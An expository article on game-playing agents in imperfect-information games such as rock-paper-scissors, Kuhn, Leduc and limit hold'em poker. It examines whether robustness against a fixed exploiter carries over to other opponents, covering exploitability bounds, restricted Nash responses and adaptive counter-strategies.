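# Whether robustness against one exploiter carries over to other opponents: evidence from imperfect-information games

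## What it means to be robust against one opponent and against all

An exploiter is an opponent built or trained to beat one particular agent. Researchers who write game-playing programs use exploiters for both testing and training. To test a finished agent, they freeze it, play an exploiter against it, and treat the exploiter's winnings as a measure of the agent's weakness. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a typical test in the fighting game Street Fighter. The trained agent's policy stays fixed while PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, trains the exploiter until it stops improving, and the exploiter's success rate serves as the estimate. Researchers also use exploiters in training, on the theory that an agent will lose its faults if it keeps meeting an opponent tailored to them. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026), for instance,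 trains a learning rule in six rounds, each of which adds a new exploiter to a mixture of other opponents.

An agent that succeeds in either procedure is robust against specific opponents, but its developers usually also want it to be robust against opponents it has never met. A result transfers if it also holds against opponents outside the set used in training or testing. Whether and when results against exploiters transfer is partly a mathematical question and partly an empirical one. The mathematics comes first because it settles more of the question than one might expect.

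### Games, strategies and the worst case

A game has imperfect information when a player must act without knowing everything that matters, such as the opponent's cards or a move the opponent makes at the same time. A player's information state is everything the player has observed so far, so situations that look the same to the player share one information state. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with Kuhn poker, a toy game with three cards. A player who holds the queen is in the same information state whether the opponent holds the jack or the king. A strategy, also called a policy, gives the probability of each action in each information state, so it must give the player with the queen the same action probabilities against either card.

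Once one player's strategy is fixed, the other player has a best response, which is a strategy that earns as much as possible against it. Most exploiters approximate a best response. A fixed exploiter is one that nobody retrains when the agent changes.

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite game of this kind has a value $v$. The first player has a strategy that earns at least $v$ on average whatever the opponent does, and the second player has a strategy that holds the first player to at most $v$ on average. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone, and in these games each player's part of an equilibrium secures the value. Schmid (2021) notes in *Search in Imperfect Information Games* that someone who plays such a strategy from both seats cannot lose on average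 to anybody. However, an equilibrium strategy may well win little from an opponent's blunders, and with three or more players it no longer guarantees that a player won't lose on average.

Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of the guarantee. It is, in the definition of *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025), what a fully rational opponent can earn above the value of the game. Write $J(\pi_1,\pi_2)$ for the first player's average payoff, and suppose the agent plays $\pi_1$ from the first seat and $\pi_2$ from the second. Its worst-case shortfall in the first seat is $v-\min_{\pi_2'}J(\pi_1,\pi_2')$. In the second seat it is $\max_{\pi_1'}J(\pi_1',\pi_2)-v$. Average the two and $v$ cancels:

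$$\mathrm{expl}(\pi)=\frac{\max_{\pi_1'}J(\pi_1',\pi_2)-\min_{\pi_2'}J(\pi_1,\pi_2')}{2}$$

This is the form that Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, use. The cancellation is a real convenience, since finding $v$ is in general as hard as finding an optimal strategy. (Some papers report the sum over the two seats under the name NashConv, which makes their numbers twice as large.)

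Averaging over seats matters because many games favour one seat. Rudolph and colleagues list the values of five games on a scale where 1 is a certain win. In two-player Liar's Dice, with two five-sided dice each, the first player's advantage is about 0.02. In 3×3 Dark Hex, a connection game in which the players cannot see each other's stones, it is 1, so even an agent that plays perfectly will lose every game from the second seat against a perfect opponent.

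Rudolph and colleagues argue for judging an agent by its worst opponent because maximising average winnings requires knowing which opponents will turn up and how often, and such a distribution may be impossible to find or may not exist. They add that in complex games, agents with low but nonzero exploitability tend to win reliably in practice. However, *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) compares a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play with a program that always resigns. Both are maximally exploitable, although the first is clearly better. The worst case measures how much an agent can lose, but not how hard the losing line is to find or how many opponents would ever find it.

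### What an exploiter can prove

Computing exploitability exactly requires working through the whole game tree. Rudolph and colleagues do this in under two minutes for games with millions of information states. The calculation is barely feasible for limit hold'em, the two-player poker variant with fixed bet sizes, which has roughly $10^{14}$ decision points. It is infeasible for no-limit hold'em, which has more than $10^{160}$. Even the programs that play no-limit hold'em have often relied on an abstraction, a smaller version of the game that merges similar hands or allows only some bet sizes. Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) put the size of such abstractions at around $10^{14}$ situations in *DeepStack*. For games on that scale, researchers test a strategy against an exploiter instead of calculating its exploitability exactly.

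An exploiter's average winnings against a strategy are a lower bound on what a best response would win. A best response by definition wins the most that any legal strategy can, and the exploiter plays a legal strategy, so on average it cannot win more. Lisý and Bowling (2016) make this argument for their own poker exploiter in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*. In the formula above, the maximum and minimum run over all strategies, and the exploiter's is one of them.

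A test therefore gives an informative bound on exploitability only if the exploiter wins on average. If it wins 0.3 per game on average over both seats, the agent's exploitability is at least 0.3, regardless of later results. If it wins nothing, the lower bound is zero, which was already known before the test. Even several failed exploiters do not establish an upper bound. They may make a large weakness less plausible, particularly if the same methods have found large weaknesses in other agents, but that inference depends on a judgement about the methods and does not follow from the definition of exploitability.

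The argument requires a "legal" exploiter, which may know the agent's full strategy but may not see its cards. Knowing the strategy is allowed because a best response is tailored to it. When Timbers and colleagues let their exploiter search ahead during play, they sample the agent's hidden information from the probabilities implied by the agent's strategy and the public events. An exploiter that searched with the real cards could win more than a best response, so its winnings would no longer give a valid bound. The bound also applies to average winnings, so luck in a short match can overstate it.

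### Rock-paper-scissors with a frozen exploiter

Rock-paper-scissors is an imperfect-information game as defined above, because each player moves without knowing the other's move. A win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. The game's value is zero and the seats are identical, so exploitability is the most that any opponent can win per game.

Suppose an agent plays rock with probability 0.5, paper with 0.3 and scissors with 0.2. An opponent who always plays paper beats rock and loses to scissors, so it earns 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 per game on average. Always playing rock earns 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, and always playing scissors earns 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. Paper is the best response, so the agent's exploitability is 0.3.

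If we then freeze that exploiter, which always plays paper, and train the agent against it, the agent's average payoff is its probability of scissors minus its probability of rock. Every shift towards scissors raises this payoff, so training ends with the agent always playing scissors.

| The agent's average payoff | against rock | against paper | against scissors | exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
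| Before training (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | +0.1 | −0.3 | +0.2 | 0.3 |
| After training (pure scissors) | −1 | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| Equal thirds | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent used to lose 0.3 per game against its exploiter and now wins every game, but its exploitability has more than tripled. Someone who retested it only against the old exploiter would conclude that it was completely fixed.

Suppose training moves the agent's three probabilities in a straight line between the two rows, from the starting mixture to pure scissors. Exploitability first falls, reaching its minimum of about 0.08 one sixth of the way along, where the agent plays about 0.42 rock, 0.25 paper and 0.33 scissors and still loses slightly to the paper player. It then climbs to 1. The score against the paper player improves at the same steady rate throughout, so it doesn't show when training against that fixed exploiter starts to make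 the agent more exploitable overall.

Testing against a fixed set of reference opponents has the same problem. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that in imperfect-information games, such tests can reward brittle agents that exploit flaws specific to those opponents and remain open to counter-exploitation. For example, an agent that always plays scissors does perfectly in tests against an opponent that always plays paper, but loses every game to one that always plays rock.

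A new exploiter trained against pure scissors would play rock, an agent trained against rock would play paper, and an agent trained against paper would play scissors again. Games like this, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, are non-transitive. Some training methods try to escape this cycle by retraining the exploiter or by keeping old opponents in a growing pool.

### What does carry over

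A guarantee against each tested opponent also holds against any mixture of them. *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling) describes mixing two strategies as flipping a possibly biased coin before the game to decide which one to play. Payoffs are linear in such mixtures, so if the agent earns $u_1$ on average against one opponent and $u_2$ against another, it earns $p\,u_1+(1-p)\,u_2$ against someone who plays the first with probability $p$ and the second otherwise. An agent that at least breaks even against each of ten exploiters therefore breaks even against anyone who picks one of the ten at random before each game. If the agent uses the same strategy in every game, this holds even when the opponent chooses based on past results, because each game is still against one of the ten.

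A guarantee against several strategies also covers an opponent who picks one of them at random before the game, but not necessarily one who picks again at each decision. Suppose an opponent chooses left or right twice in a row, and the agent breaks even when the choices match and loses 1 when they differ. The agent breaks even against "always left", against "always right", and against an opponent who tosses a coin before the game to decide between them. Against an opponent who tosses a new coin for each choice, it loses half a point per game on average. Schmid calls averaging strategies separately in each state, as this last opponent does, a common mistake. In his example, one strategy reaches a situation with probability 0.64 and another with probability 0.04. A coin toss between them before the game gives a probability of 0.34, while averaging them separately in each state gives 0.25.

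A good average score against an opponent pool, the set of opponents that an agent trains against, is a weaker result than a good score against each member. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing scissors breaks even against an opponent who plays rock half the time and paper half the time, but it loses every game to an opponent who always plays rock.

In principle, one could show that an agent is robust against all opponents by testing it against every deterministic strategy, because every strategy has at least one deterministic best response. Rock-paper-scissors requires three such tests. Leduc hold'em, a research game with six cards and two betting rounds, has only 288 information states, but Bowling and colleagues put the number of its deterministic strategies at more than $10^{86}$.

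Results against opponents who play much like a tested one are also fairly safe to predict. If a new opponent plays the tested strategy in nine games out of ten and something unknown in the tenth, linearity limits the harm to a tenth of the worst possible result. Pure scissors still earns at least 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 per game against an opponent who plays paper nine times in ten. In practice, people rely heavily on such assumptions about opponents, usually without stating them.

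Without some such assumption, nothing follows about strategies outside the tested set. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proves this for games in which each player can send the other $n$ bits of information through moves before a win or a loss becomes unattainable. For any table of wins, draws and losses among $2^n$ strategies (rounded down), such a game contains a set of strategies that produces exactly that table, provided that B loses to A whenever A beats B. For noughts and crosses, $n$ is 5.58, enough for any table of 47 strategies. So an agent can beat 45 opponents and lose to the 46th, and no one could predict that loss from its win-loss record against the first 45.

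The proof in the same paper, however, relies on strange strategies that people are unlikely to play, suited neither to trying hard to win nor to trying to lose. Czarnecki and colleagues hypothesise that real games are shaped like a spinning top, with many cycles at middling levels of skill and few near the strongest play. They find this shape in all nine games they examine. If it also holds for the agents that training produces, beating strong opponents is decent evidence about how an agent will do against weaker ones. But the hypothesis is about the games people like to play, and an exploiter searches for exceptions to the pattern.

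### What hidden information adds

Cycles do not require hidden information. By the same theorem, Go, where both players see the whole board, contains a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies. But a perfect-information game always has an optimal strategy that never randomises, whereas an agent in a game with hidden information may need to randomise to be safe. In rock-paper-scissors, every deterministic strategy loses 1 per game to its best response, and the only safe strategy is to play each move a third of the time. Poker also requires randomising, because a player who bets only good hands, or always bluffs with the same bad ones, lets opponents infer their hand from their bets.

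Training against a fixed exploiter, by contrast, does not reward an agent for keeping a mixed strategy, because a deterministic best response always exists. The agent in the example stopped randomising for this reason. Randomising is an advantage only against an opponent who might adapt.

In Kuhn poker, for example, each player starts by putting one chip in the pot. The agent holds the queen and passes, and the opponent bets a second chip. If the agent folds, it loses 1 chip. If it calls, it wins 2 against the jack and loses 2 against the king. Suppose the opponent bets every king and bluffs with a fraction $b$ of its jacks. The opponent is equally likely to be dealt either card, so a call earns $2(b-1)/(1+b)$ on average, which is better than the −1 from folding exactly when $b$ exceeds one third.

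An exploiter that never bluffs teaches the agent to fold here every time, which is correct against that exploiter. A new opponent who bets every jack then wins the pot with each of those bets, although the agent would have broken even by calling. The agent sees the same card and the same bet as before, but the right action has changed because the new opponent plays the hidden card differently. Moravčík and colleagues describe the general problem as recursive. The correct decision depends on what the opponent probably holds, which the opponent's past actions reveal, but how they reveal it depends on how the opponent interprets the agent's own actions. An agent that has learned to read one exploiter's bets may therefore have learned little that helps it against other opponents.

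Hidden information also makes cycles hard to avoid in training. Rudolph and colleagues point out that it gives rise to cyclical best responses, so naive self-play, in which an agent trains against its own current or earlier versions, can end in a maximally exploitable policy. The need to randomise only partly explains this, because cycles can occur even when a deterministic strategy is safe. Schmid gives the example of rock-paper-scissors with a fourth action, water, that draws against everything. Always playing water is perfectly safe, but a sequence of best responses can still cycle through rock, paper and scissors forever without finding it.

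### How to read poker results

Much of the evidence comes from two-player Texas hold'em, where researchers measure results in thousandths of a big blind per hand, or mbb/h. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets, and the other player puts in half as much. A player who folds every hand loses 1,000 mbb in one seat and 500 in the other, an average of 750 mbb/h. This is the natural benchmark for exploitability, because a program that can lose more than that to its worst-case opponent would limit its losses better by folding every hand. Johanson and colleagues use thousandths of a small bet, which equals the big blind in limit hold'em.

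Differences between good players are far smaller. In 2015 the program Claudico lost to a team of professionals by 91 mbb/h, which commentators called a huge margin. Fewer than 24 mbb/h separated the top three programs in the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition. Johanson and colleagues estimate that a player who is 10 mbb/h stronger than another needs over a million hands to be 95% certain of coming out ahead. Bowling and colleagues put the low end of the scale at 1 mbb/h. They imagine someone playing the perfect counter-strategy against a program with an exploitability below that level, at 200 hands an hour, twelve hours a day, for seventy years, or about 61 million hands. That player would still have at least a one-in-twenty chance of ending up behind.

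## Poker programs built to beat one opponent, tested against others

In rock-paper-scissors, it is easy to construct a counter-strategy that beats one opponent and loses to another. In 2007, Johanson and colleagues tested whether the same happens with poker programs. They built a counter-strategy to each of seven programs for two-player limit hold'em, then played every counter-strategy against all seven programs and an eighth.

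Two of the eight programs, PsOpti4 and PsOpti6, together made up Hyperborean, which won the 2006 AAAI Computer Poker Competition. S1239, S1399 and S2298, called the S-bots, are approximate equilibrium strategies from a single research effort. A60 and A80 are failed attempts at exploitative play, and each can lose more than 1,000 mbb/h. CFR5 is a newer approximate equilibrium strategy.

### Frequentist best response

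The researchers could not compute a best response in the full game, so they used an approximation called frequentist best response. First, the target program plays about five million hands against an opponent that calls and raises with equal probability. Because this opponent never folds, the hands reach every betting sequence that the target's own actions allow. If the target played against itself, it would take far more hands to reach the same sequences.

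Next, the researchers assign each of the target's decisions to an information state in an abstraction, which sorts possible holdings by strength into five equal groups in each betting round. They then build a model of the target that takes each action as often as the target did in that information state. For example, if the target raised in 30 of 100 cases in an information state, the model raises there with probability 0.3. Where they have no observations, the model always calls. Finally, they compute a best response to the model inside the abstraction and play it in the real game.

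The resulting strategy is a best response to a simplified model of the target, so it may miss weaknesses that the model leaves out. Its average winnings are still a lower bound on the target's exploitability. It won 137 mbb/h against PsOpti4, compared with 75 for the best earlier exploiter.

### The cross-table

The table shows five of the seven counter-strategies, with CFR5 for comparison. Entries are the row player's winnings in mbb/h. The last column averages over all eight opponents, including two not shown.

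| | PsOpti4 | A60 | A80 | S1239 | S1399 | CFR5 | average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response to PsOpti4 | +137 | −227 | −231 | −106 | −85 | −210 | −129 |
| Response to A60 | −442 | +2,170 | −701 | −359 | −305 | −620 | −142 |
| Response to A80 | −312 | −557 | +1,048 | −251 | −231 | −331 | −148 |
| Response to S1239 | −20 | −89 | −42 | +106 | +91 | −87 | +3 |
| Response to S1399 | −43 | −48 | −77 | +75 | +118 | −109 | −11 |
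| CFR5 | +36 | +93 | +41 | +70 | +68 | 0 | +56 |

Every counter-strategy beats its own target, but in the full table the counter-strategies lose 42 of their 49 pairings with other programs. The margin of error is 2 mbb/h for most pairings and 20 mbb/h for those involving PsOpti4 or PsOpti6, which is far too small to explain the pattern.

The counter-strategy built to beat A60 wins 2,170 mbb/h from it, nearly three times what A60 would lose by folding every hand. But it loses to all seven other programs, by 305 to 701 mbb/h, and its overall average is negative despite its win over A60. A60 is a very weak program, yet all six counter-strategies built to beat other programs lose to it, by 48 to 557 mbb/h. CFR5, which was not built to beat a particular opponent, loses to none of the seven targeted programs, but it wins only 93 mbb/h from A60, less than a twentieth of what the counter-strategy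 to A60 wins.

A best response can do badly against other opponents partly because it need not play sensibly in situations that its target never creates. If the model of A60 never makes a certain raise, every reply to that raise is equally good in the calculation, even a terrible one. A different opponent who does make the raise will therefore face an arbitrary reply.

The S-bots are a partial exception. S1239 and S1399 come from the same algorithm and the same abstraction, and differ only in how many iterations the algorithm ran. The response to S1399 beats S1239 by 75 mbb/h, against 106 for the response built for S1239. Johanson and colleagues take this 30% drop as a sign that even a slight change in the opponent hurts. The other 70% carried over, but CFR5 wins 70 mbb/h from S1239 without any model of it, so the response to S1399 gains just 5 mbb/h over ordinary equilibrium play. The response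 to S1239 gains more against S1399, winning 91 mbb/h where CFR5 wins 68. Both responses lose to the third S-bot, S2298, by 32 and 46 mbb/h.

### Restricted Nash response

A best response relies entirely on the model being right, so Johanson and colleagues wanted a strategy between it and CFR5. They imagine facing a new version of a known program, which plays perhaps 75% of its hands as before and the rest in some unknown way. This can be treated as a game in which, before each hand, a hidden chance move decides whether the opponent must follow the model for the whole hand, with probability $p$, or may play anything. The other player cannot see the outcome and needs one strategy for both cases. That player's equilibrium strategy is the restricted Nash response. With $p=0$ it is an ordinary equilibrium strategy, and with $p=1$ it is a best response to the model.

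Against the earlier rock-paper-scissors player (rock 0.5, paper 0.3, scissors 0.2), always playing paper wins 0.3 per game but has an exploitability of 1. When $p$ is below two thirds, the restricted Nash response plays each move a third of the time, which is perfectly safe. When $p$ is between two thirds and five sixths, it plays rock a third of the time and paper two thirds of the time. This wins 0.167 per game from the same player, more than half the maximum, with an exploitability of one third. When $p$ is above five sixths, the response always plays paper. Playing pure paper in a random third of games and equal thirds in the rest is a worse compromise, since it has the same exploitability as the rock-and-paper mix but wins only 0.1 per game.

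The trade-off curves for hold'em have a similar shape. Johanson and colleagues varied $p$ and plotted what the response won from models of PsOpti4 and A80 against the response's own exploitability. Both curves rise steeply and then flatten, so giving up a small part of the winnings removes most of the exploitability. Milec, Kubíček and Lisý (2024), in *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games*, later adapted the method to games too large to hold in memory. In Leduc hold'em, the six-card research game, their version achieved over half the possible gain with almost no exploitability.

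A theorem in the 2007 paper establishes that these trade-offs are the best available for a given model. If a restricted Nash response with $p>0$ has exploitability $\varepsilon$, no strategy with exploitability of $\varepsilon$ or less wins more from the model. To see why, let $v$ be the value of the game and $u$ the response's payoff against the model. In the modified game, the free part of the opponent does as much damage as possible, so the response earns

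$$p\,u+(1-p)(v-\varepsilon).$$

Any other strategy that has exploitability of at most $\varepsilon$ and earns $u'$ against the model would earn at least $p\,u'+(1-p)(v-\varepsilon)$ against the same opponent. The response is a best response to that opponent, so $u\ge u'$.

The theorem concerns the modeled opponent and the worst-case opponent. Against any other opponent, it guarantees only an expected payoff of at least $v-\varepsilon$ and gives no reason to expect a profit.

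Johanson and colleagues then repeated the tournament, choosing $p$ for each target so that $\varepsilon$ was about 100 mbb/h in the abstraction. (Exploitability can differ in the full game, as later exact calculations for competition programs confirmed.) The restricted response to A60 won 582 mbb/h from A60 instead of 2,170, and its worst result was a loss of 45 to CFR5. Together, the seven restricted responses won 36 of their 49 matches against programs other than their targets.

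The restricted response to A60 does worse than CFR5 against every program except A60, so tailoring it to A60 helped only against A60. Its robustness against the others comes from the free opponent in the modified game. Some of the benefit of tailoring did carry over between S1399 and S1239, which are very similar programs. The restricted response to S1399 won 105 from S1239, which is 35 more than CFR5 won and only 6 less than S1239's own restricted response won.

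The optimality result also depends on the model being accurate. Johanson and Bowling (2009), in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, tested this on a near-equilibrium program, based on an earlier one called Orange, which a counter-strategy in the same abstraction can beat by at most 28 mbb/h. As they raised $p$, the responses won more from the model and markedly less from the actual program. With fewer than 100,000 observed hands, raising $p$ made the responses both more exploitable and less profitable. A million hands of the program playing itself were of no use, because they left large parts of the game unobserved, and in those parts the model simply calls. A counter-strategy can thus fail to transfer even from a model of a program to the program itself.

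Their remedy, the data biased response, sets a separate probability for each information state. The probability is zero where there are no observations and rises as observations accumulate, for example reaching its maximum after ten. In unobserved parts of the game, the strategy is therefore computed against a worst-case opponent instead of one who always calls. The resulting strategies worked with self-play data and did little harm when observations were scarce.

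### Agents that adapt during play

The counter-strategies so far are all fixed before the match, but the 2007 paper also tests a player that changes its strategy during the match. Johanson and colleagues took the responses to PsOpti4, A80, S1399 and S2298 and used UCB1, a standard rule for choosing among options with unknown payoffs, to pick one for each hand based on past results. They tested this player in 1,000-hand matches against those four programs and two by outside developers, BluffBot and Monash.

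When the player chose among plain best responses, it won more on average than CFR5 did against the four known programs, but only because it won so much from A80. It did poorly against the two outside programs. When it chose among restricted Nash responses, it won more than CFR5 did, both from the known programs on average and from the outside programs. Two programs are a small sample, but they are the only opponents in the paper with no connection to the programs used to build the strategies.

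Recent agents replace this menu of four strategies with a neural network that takes the match history as input. In *In-Context Exploiter for Extensive-Form Games*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on the learning histories of agents that had each faced one of many generated opponents. Without retraining, the transformer earned more than equilibrium play did against 20 randomly sampled new opponents in small games, including Leduc hold'em.

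Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, build on AlphaHoldem, a poker agent that learns by playing against a league of its own strongest earlier versions. They add a transformer that first summarises each completed hand and then combines the summaries into a description of the session. They also widen the opponent pool with hand-written weak players, such as a "maniac" who raises 95% of the time, and with a buffer of the agent's past selves. In Leduc hold'em, the trained agent wins 1.10 big blinds per hand from the eight weak players it trained with and 1.16 from twelve that it had never met. (Bets in Leduc are large relative to the unit, so these numbers do not compare with hold'em results.)

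The agent wins slightly more per hand from new opponents than from its training opponents, but the new ones are easier to beat. According to the paper's tables, a best response would win 1.53 per hand on average from the training opponents and 1.92 from the new ones. The agent therefore collects about 72% of the possible winnings from the training opponents and 60% from the new ones. In Kuhn poker the drop is steeper, from over 90% to about half. The transfer is substantial, and much better than that of any of the 2007 best responses, but it is incomplete.

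*StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026) gets different results with a related design. Its transformer receives running counts of how often the opponent folds, calls and raises in different situations. In the first phase of training, the agent follows an equilibrium strategy while the network learns to predict the opponent's actions. In the second, the network learns to imitate best responses to its training opponents. Training also pulls it back towards equilibrium, more strongly when the opponent is less exploitable. The 50 training opponents are distorted versions of an equilibrium strategy.

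Against twelve new opponents, StratFormer gains an average of 0.106 big blinds per hand over equilibrium play. Its gain of 0.821 against one hyper-aggressive opponent makes up almost two thirds of the total, and without that opponent the average falls to 0.041. StratFormer does worse than equilibrium play against four of the twelve. Its worst result, 0.171 below equilibrium play, comes against an opponent who calls somewhat too often, and against a more extreme caller the gain is close to zero. The agent had learned to predict opponents' actions, but Caen and colleagues suspect that it bluffs too much against opponents who rarely fold.

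### Whether the newer results contradict the old table

In the 2007 table, fixed counter-strategies fail against almost every opponent except the one they were built to beat, while the 2026 agents profit from opponents they did not face in training. The results are compatible because the newer agents do not play one fixed strategy. Murgoci and colleagues isolated the effect of adapting by hiding the history of earlier hands from the trained AlphaExploitem, which forces it to play the same way against everyone. Its winnings fell to 0.54 per hand against the training opponents and 0.52 against new ones. An equilibrium strategy wins 0.41 and 0.53 from the same two groups. Without the history, the agent still does better than equilibrium play against the opponents it trained with, but not against the new ones, which is a milder version of the 2007 pattern. Murgoci and colleagues write that the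 agent without history stays above the equilibrium level in both groups, but their numbers support this only for the training opponents.

The new opponents are also fairly similar to the old ones. Murgoci and colleagues describe theirs as combinations or perturbations of the training styles, and one is a maniac who raises 75% of the time instead of 95%. StratFormer's test opponents come from the same distortion procedure as its training opponents, with different random seeds. The best comparison in the old table may therefore be the S-bots, where some of the gain carried over, rather than A60 and CFR5.

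These tests also don't establish that the agents are safe. Both papers support their claims of safety with matches against an equilibrium player. AlphaExploitem loses slightly to it, and StratFormer loses 0.050 more than equilibrium play would. But an agent can do well in such a match and still be easy to exploit. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses scissors breaks even against an equilibrium player, who chooses each move a third of the time, but loses every round to an opponent who always chooses rock.

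*SafeAdapt-Poker* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) tested old and new methods on the same held-out Leduc opponents and compared each method with an equilibrium program. A plain best response gained 0.110 against weak opponents but lost 0.083 against strong ones and 0.185 against the worst. The restricted Nash response gained 0.041 against weak opponents and lost 0.016 against strong ones and 0.042 against the worst. StratFormer gained more, 0.066, for similar losses of 0.019 and 0.045. Hu and colleagues' new method, which limits how far the agent may stray from equilibrium over a whole session, gained 0.072 and lost 0.005 and 0.013. Nearly twenty years of work have made the losses much smaller, but every method that gained against the weak opponents still lost something against the strong ones.

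### Confidence-scheduled restricted responses

If an agent learns from an opponent's past play, the opponent can mislead it. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) addresses this with a limit on losses that does not depend on the agent's beliefs about its opponent. The method, confidence-scheduled restricted responses, starts from an equilibrium strategy and counts the opponent's actions in broad categories of situations. It treats a frequency as a weakness only when its confidence interval lies clearly away from the equilibrium frequency, and even then it models only the smallest deviation consistent with the data. It then computes restricted responses to this model for various values of $p$. Before using a response, it calculates the response's exact exploitability and rejects it if that exceeds a fixed budget, here 0.15 chips per hand. A wrong model may reduce the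 agent's profit, but in expectation the agent cannot lose more than the budget relative to the game's value, apart from small numerical errors.

Li and Huang tested the method in Leduc hold'em on twelve "concentrated" opponents, who play an equilibrium strategy except for one or two blunders, and twelve "diffuse" ones, who deviate slightly almost everywhere. Late in matches of 800 hands, the agent gained an average of 0.209 chips per hand over equilibrium play, out of a possible 1.169, and profited from 13 of the 24 opponents. Choosing by coin toss between equilibrium play and a full best response to the same model gained slightly more, 0.227, but had an exploitability of 2.04, nearly fourteen times the budget.

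The adaptive opponents are the harder test. One computed a new best response whenever the agent changed its strategy. The agent never lost more than 0.063 chips in expectation on any hand against it, while the same system without a budget lost 1.79 per hand. Another opponent first played badly in an obvious way, then switched to a best response once the agent began to exploit its mistakes. The agent lost an average of 0.009 chips per hand to this opponent, while the version without a budget lost 1.25. A third opponent played an equilibrium strategy for 400 hands before it began to deviate. The agent did not detect the deviation in time and kept playing its equilibrium strategy, which was safe but earned nothing extra.

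A drawback of the method is that it misses such opportunities. A version of the detector suited to longer matches confirmed a weakness in only 1 of the 12 diffuse opponents within 800 hands, in 5 within 2,400 and in 7 within 5,000. In a larger variant of Leduc with five card ranks, three opponents had blunders worth at least 1.30 chips per hand to a best response, but the agent won nothing from them because the blunders occurred in a situation too rare to confirm in 800 hands.

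Li and Huang also tested their agent against twelve Liar's Dice opponents produced by separate training runs rather than designed by hand. The agent made a small profit against eleven of them, averaging 0.0065 per game, since most were already close to equilibrium. Its guarantee holds against any opponent because it rests on an exact best-response calculation, which takes about 3 milliseconds in Leduc and 22 in this small version of Liar's Dice. Full-size poker would require approximate best responses, and Li and Huang leave that extension to future work.

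## Tournament results and the exact worst case in limit hold'em

An exact best response takes milliseconds to compute in Leduc hold'em, but in limit hold'em the calculation long seemed impossible. The standard method visits each of the game's roughly $9\times10^{17}$ states once, so a computer checking three billion states per second would need ten years. The Annual Computer Poker Competition therefore ranked its programs by matches alone. Most entrants were trying to approximate an equilibrium, but nobody knew how close they had come. In 2011, Johanson, Waugh and colleagues described a much faster calculation in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* and used it to measure the exact exploitability of more than three dozen strategies, including seven programs from the 2010 competition.

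### Walking the tree of public events

Finding a best response requires working out, for every situation the exploiter could face, how likely the agent is to hold each possible hand, then picking the action with the highest average payoff. These probabilities depend on the agent's strategy, the bets so far and the cards on the table, but not on the exploiter's own hand, except that two players cannot hold the same card. The standard method still looks up the agent's strategy again for each hand the exploiter might hold.

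Johanson and colleagues instead walk through the tree of public events, which contains only what both players can see. At each point in this tree, they look up the agent's action probabilities once and use them for all of the exploiter's possible hands (up to 1,326). They estimate that this change alone made the calculation about 110 times faster.

Three other changes save more time. At a showdown only the ranking of the hands matters, so the program sorts the hands by strength and keeps running totals instead of comparing every pair. It also treats deals that differ only by a swap of suits as one deal, which makes the tree 21.5 times smaller and is valid if the agent plays those deals identically. Finally, it splits the game after the first betting round into 24,570 independent parts. Each part takes four and a half minutes on average, so the whole calculation takes 76 days on one processor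 and just over a day on 72. All of these steps are exact, so the result is the agent's exploitability rather than a lower bound on it.

For scale, a player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb/h, one who always calls can lose 1,163, and one who always raises can lose 3,698. Human professionals have a rule of thumb that a strong player should aim to win at least 50 mbb/h.

### The 2010 competition

The competition had two events in two-player limit hold'em. In the total-bankroll event, the winner is the program that wins the most from all the others combined. The instant run-off repeatedly eliminates the program with the lowest winnings until one is left. According to results published by the University of Alberta's Computer Poker Research Group (CPRG, 2010), PULPO won the total-bankroll event and Rockhopper won the run-off, followed by GGValuta and the group's own entry, Hyperborean.IRO.

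The table compares the programs' match results with their exploitability. The results against Hyperborean.IRO come from Johanson's 2016 doctoral thesis, *Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies*, which extends the 2011 table. All numbers are in mbb/h, and the match results have margins of error between 2 and 6.

| | against Rockhopper | against Hyperborean.IRO | exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
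| Hyperborean.IRO | −3 | – | 135 |
| Hyperborean.TBR | −1 | +3 | 141 |
| GGValuta | −7 | +3 | 237 |
| Rockhopper | – | +3 | 300 |
| GS6.IRO | −37 | −31 | 318 |
| PULPO | −9 | −2 | 399 |
| Littlerock | −77 | −70 | 422 |

A best response would win 399 mbb/h from PULPO and 135 from Hyperborean.IRO, so PULPO is about three times as exploitable. Their match results were much closer. PULPO lost 9 mbb/h to Rockhopper and Hyperborean.IRO lost 3, and the match between the two was too close to determine which was stronger. Rockhopper's winnings against PULPO are a lower bound on PULPO's exploitability, but only about 2% of the true value. One likely reason the bound is so low is that most programs in the competition were approximate equilibrium strategies, which are not designed to exploit a particular opponent's weaknesses.

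No one could have predicted the match results from the exploitabilities either. The top three programs in the run-off finished in order of exploitability, with the most exploitable first (300, 237 and 135). Rockhopper and GS6.IRO are almost equally exploitable, yet Rockhopper beat GS6.IRO by 37 mbb/h. PULPO won the total-bankroll event although it was the second most exploitable of the seven. Unlike the others, it was not designed to approximate an equilibrium. It plays a deterministic strategy, which is risky in poker but does better against weak opponents. It won 125 mbb/h from Littlerock, while Rockhopper won 77 and Hyperborean.IRO won 70.

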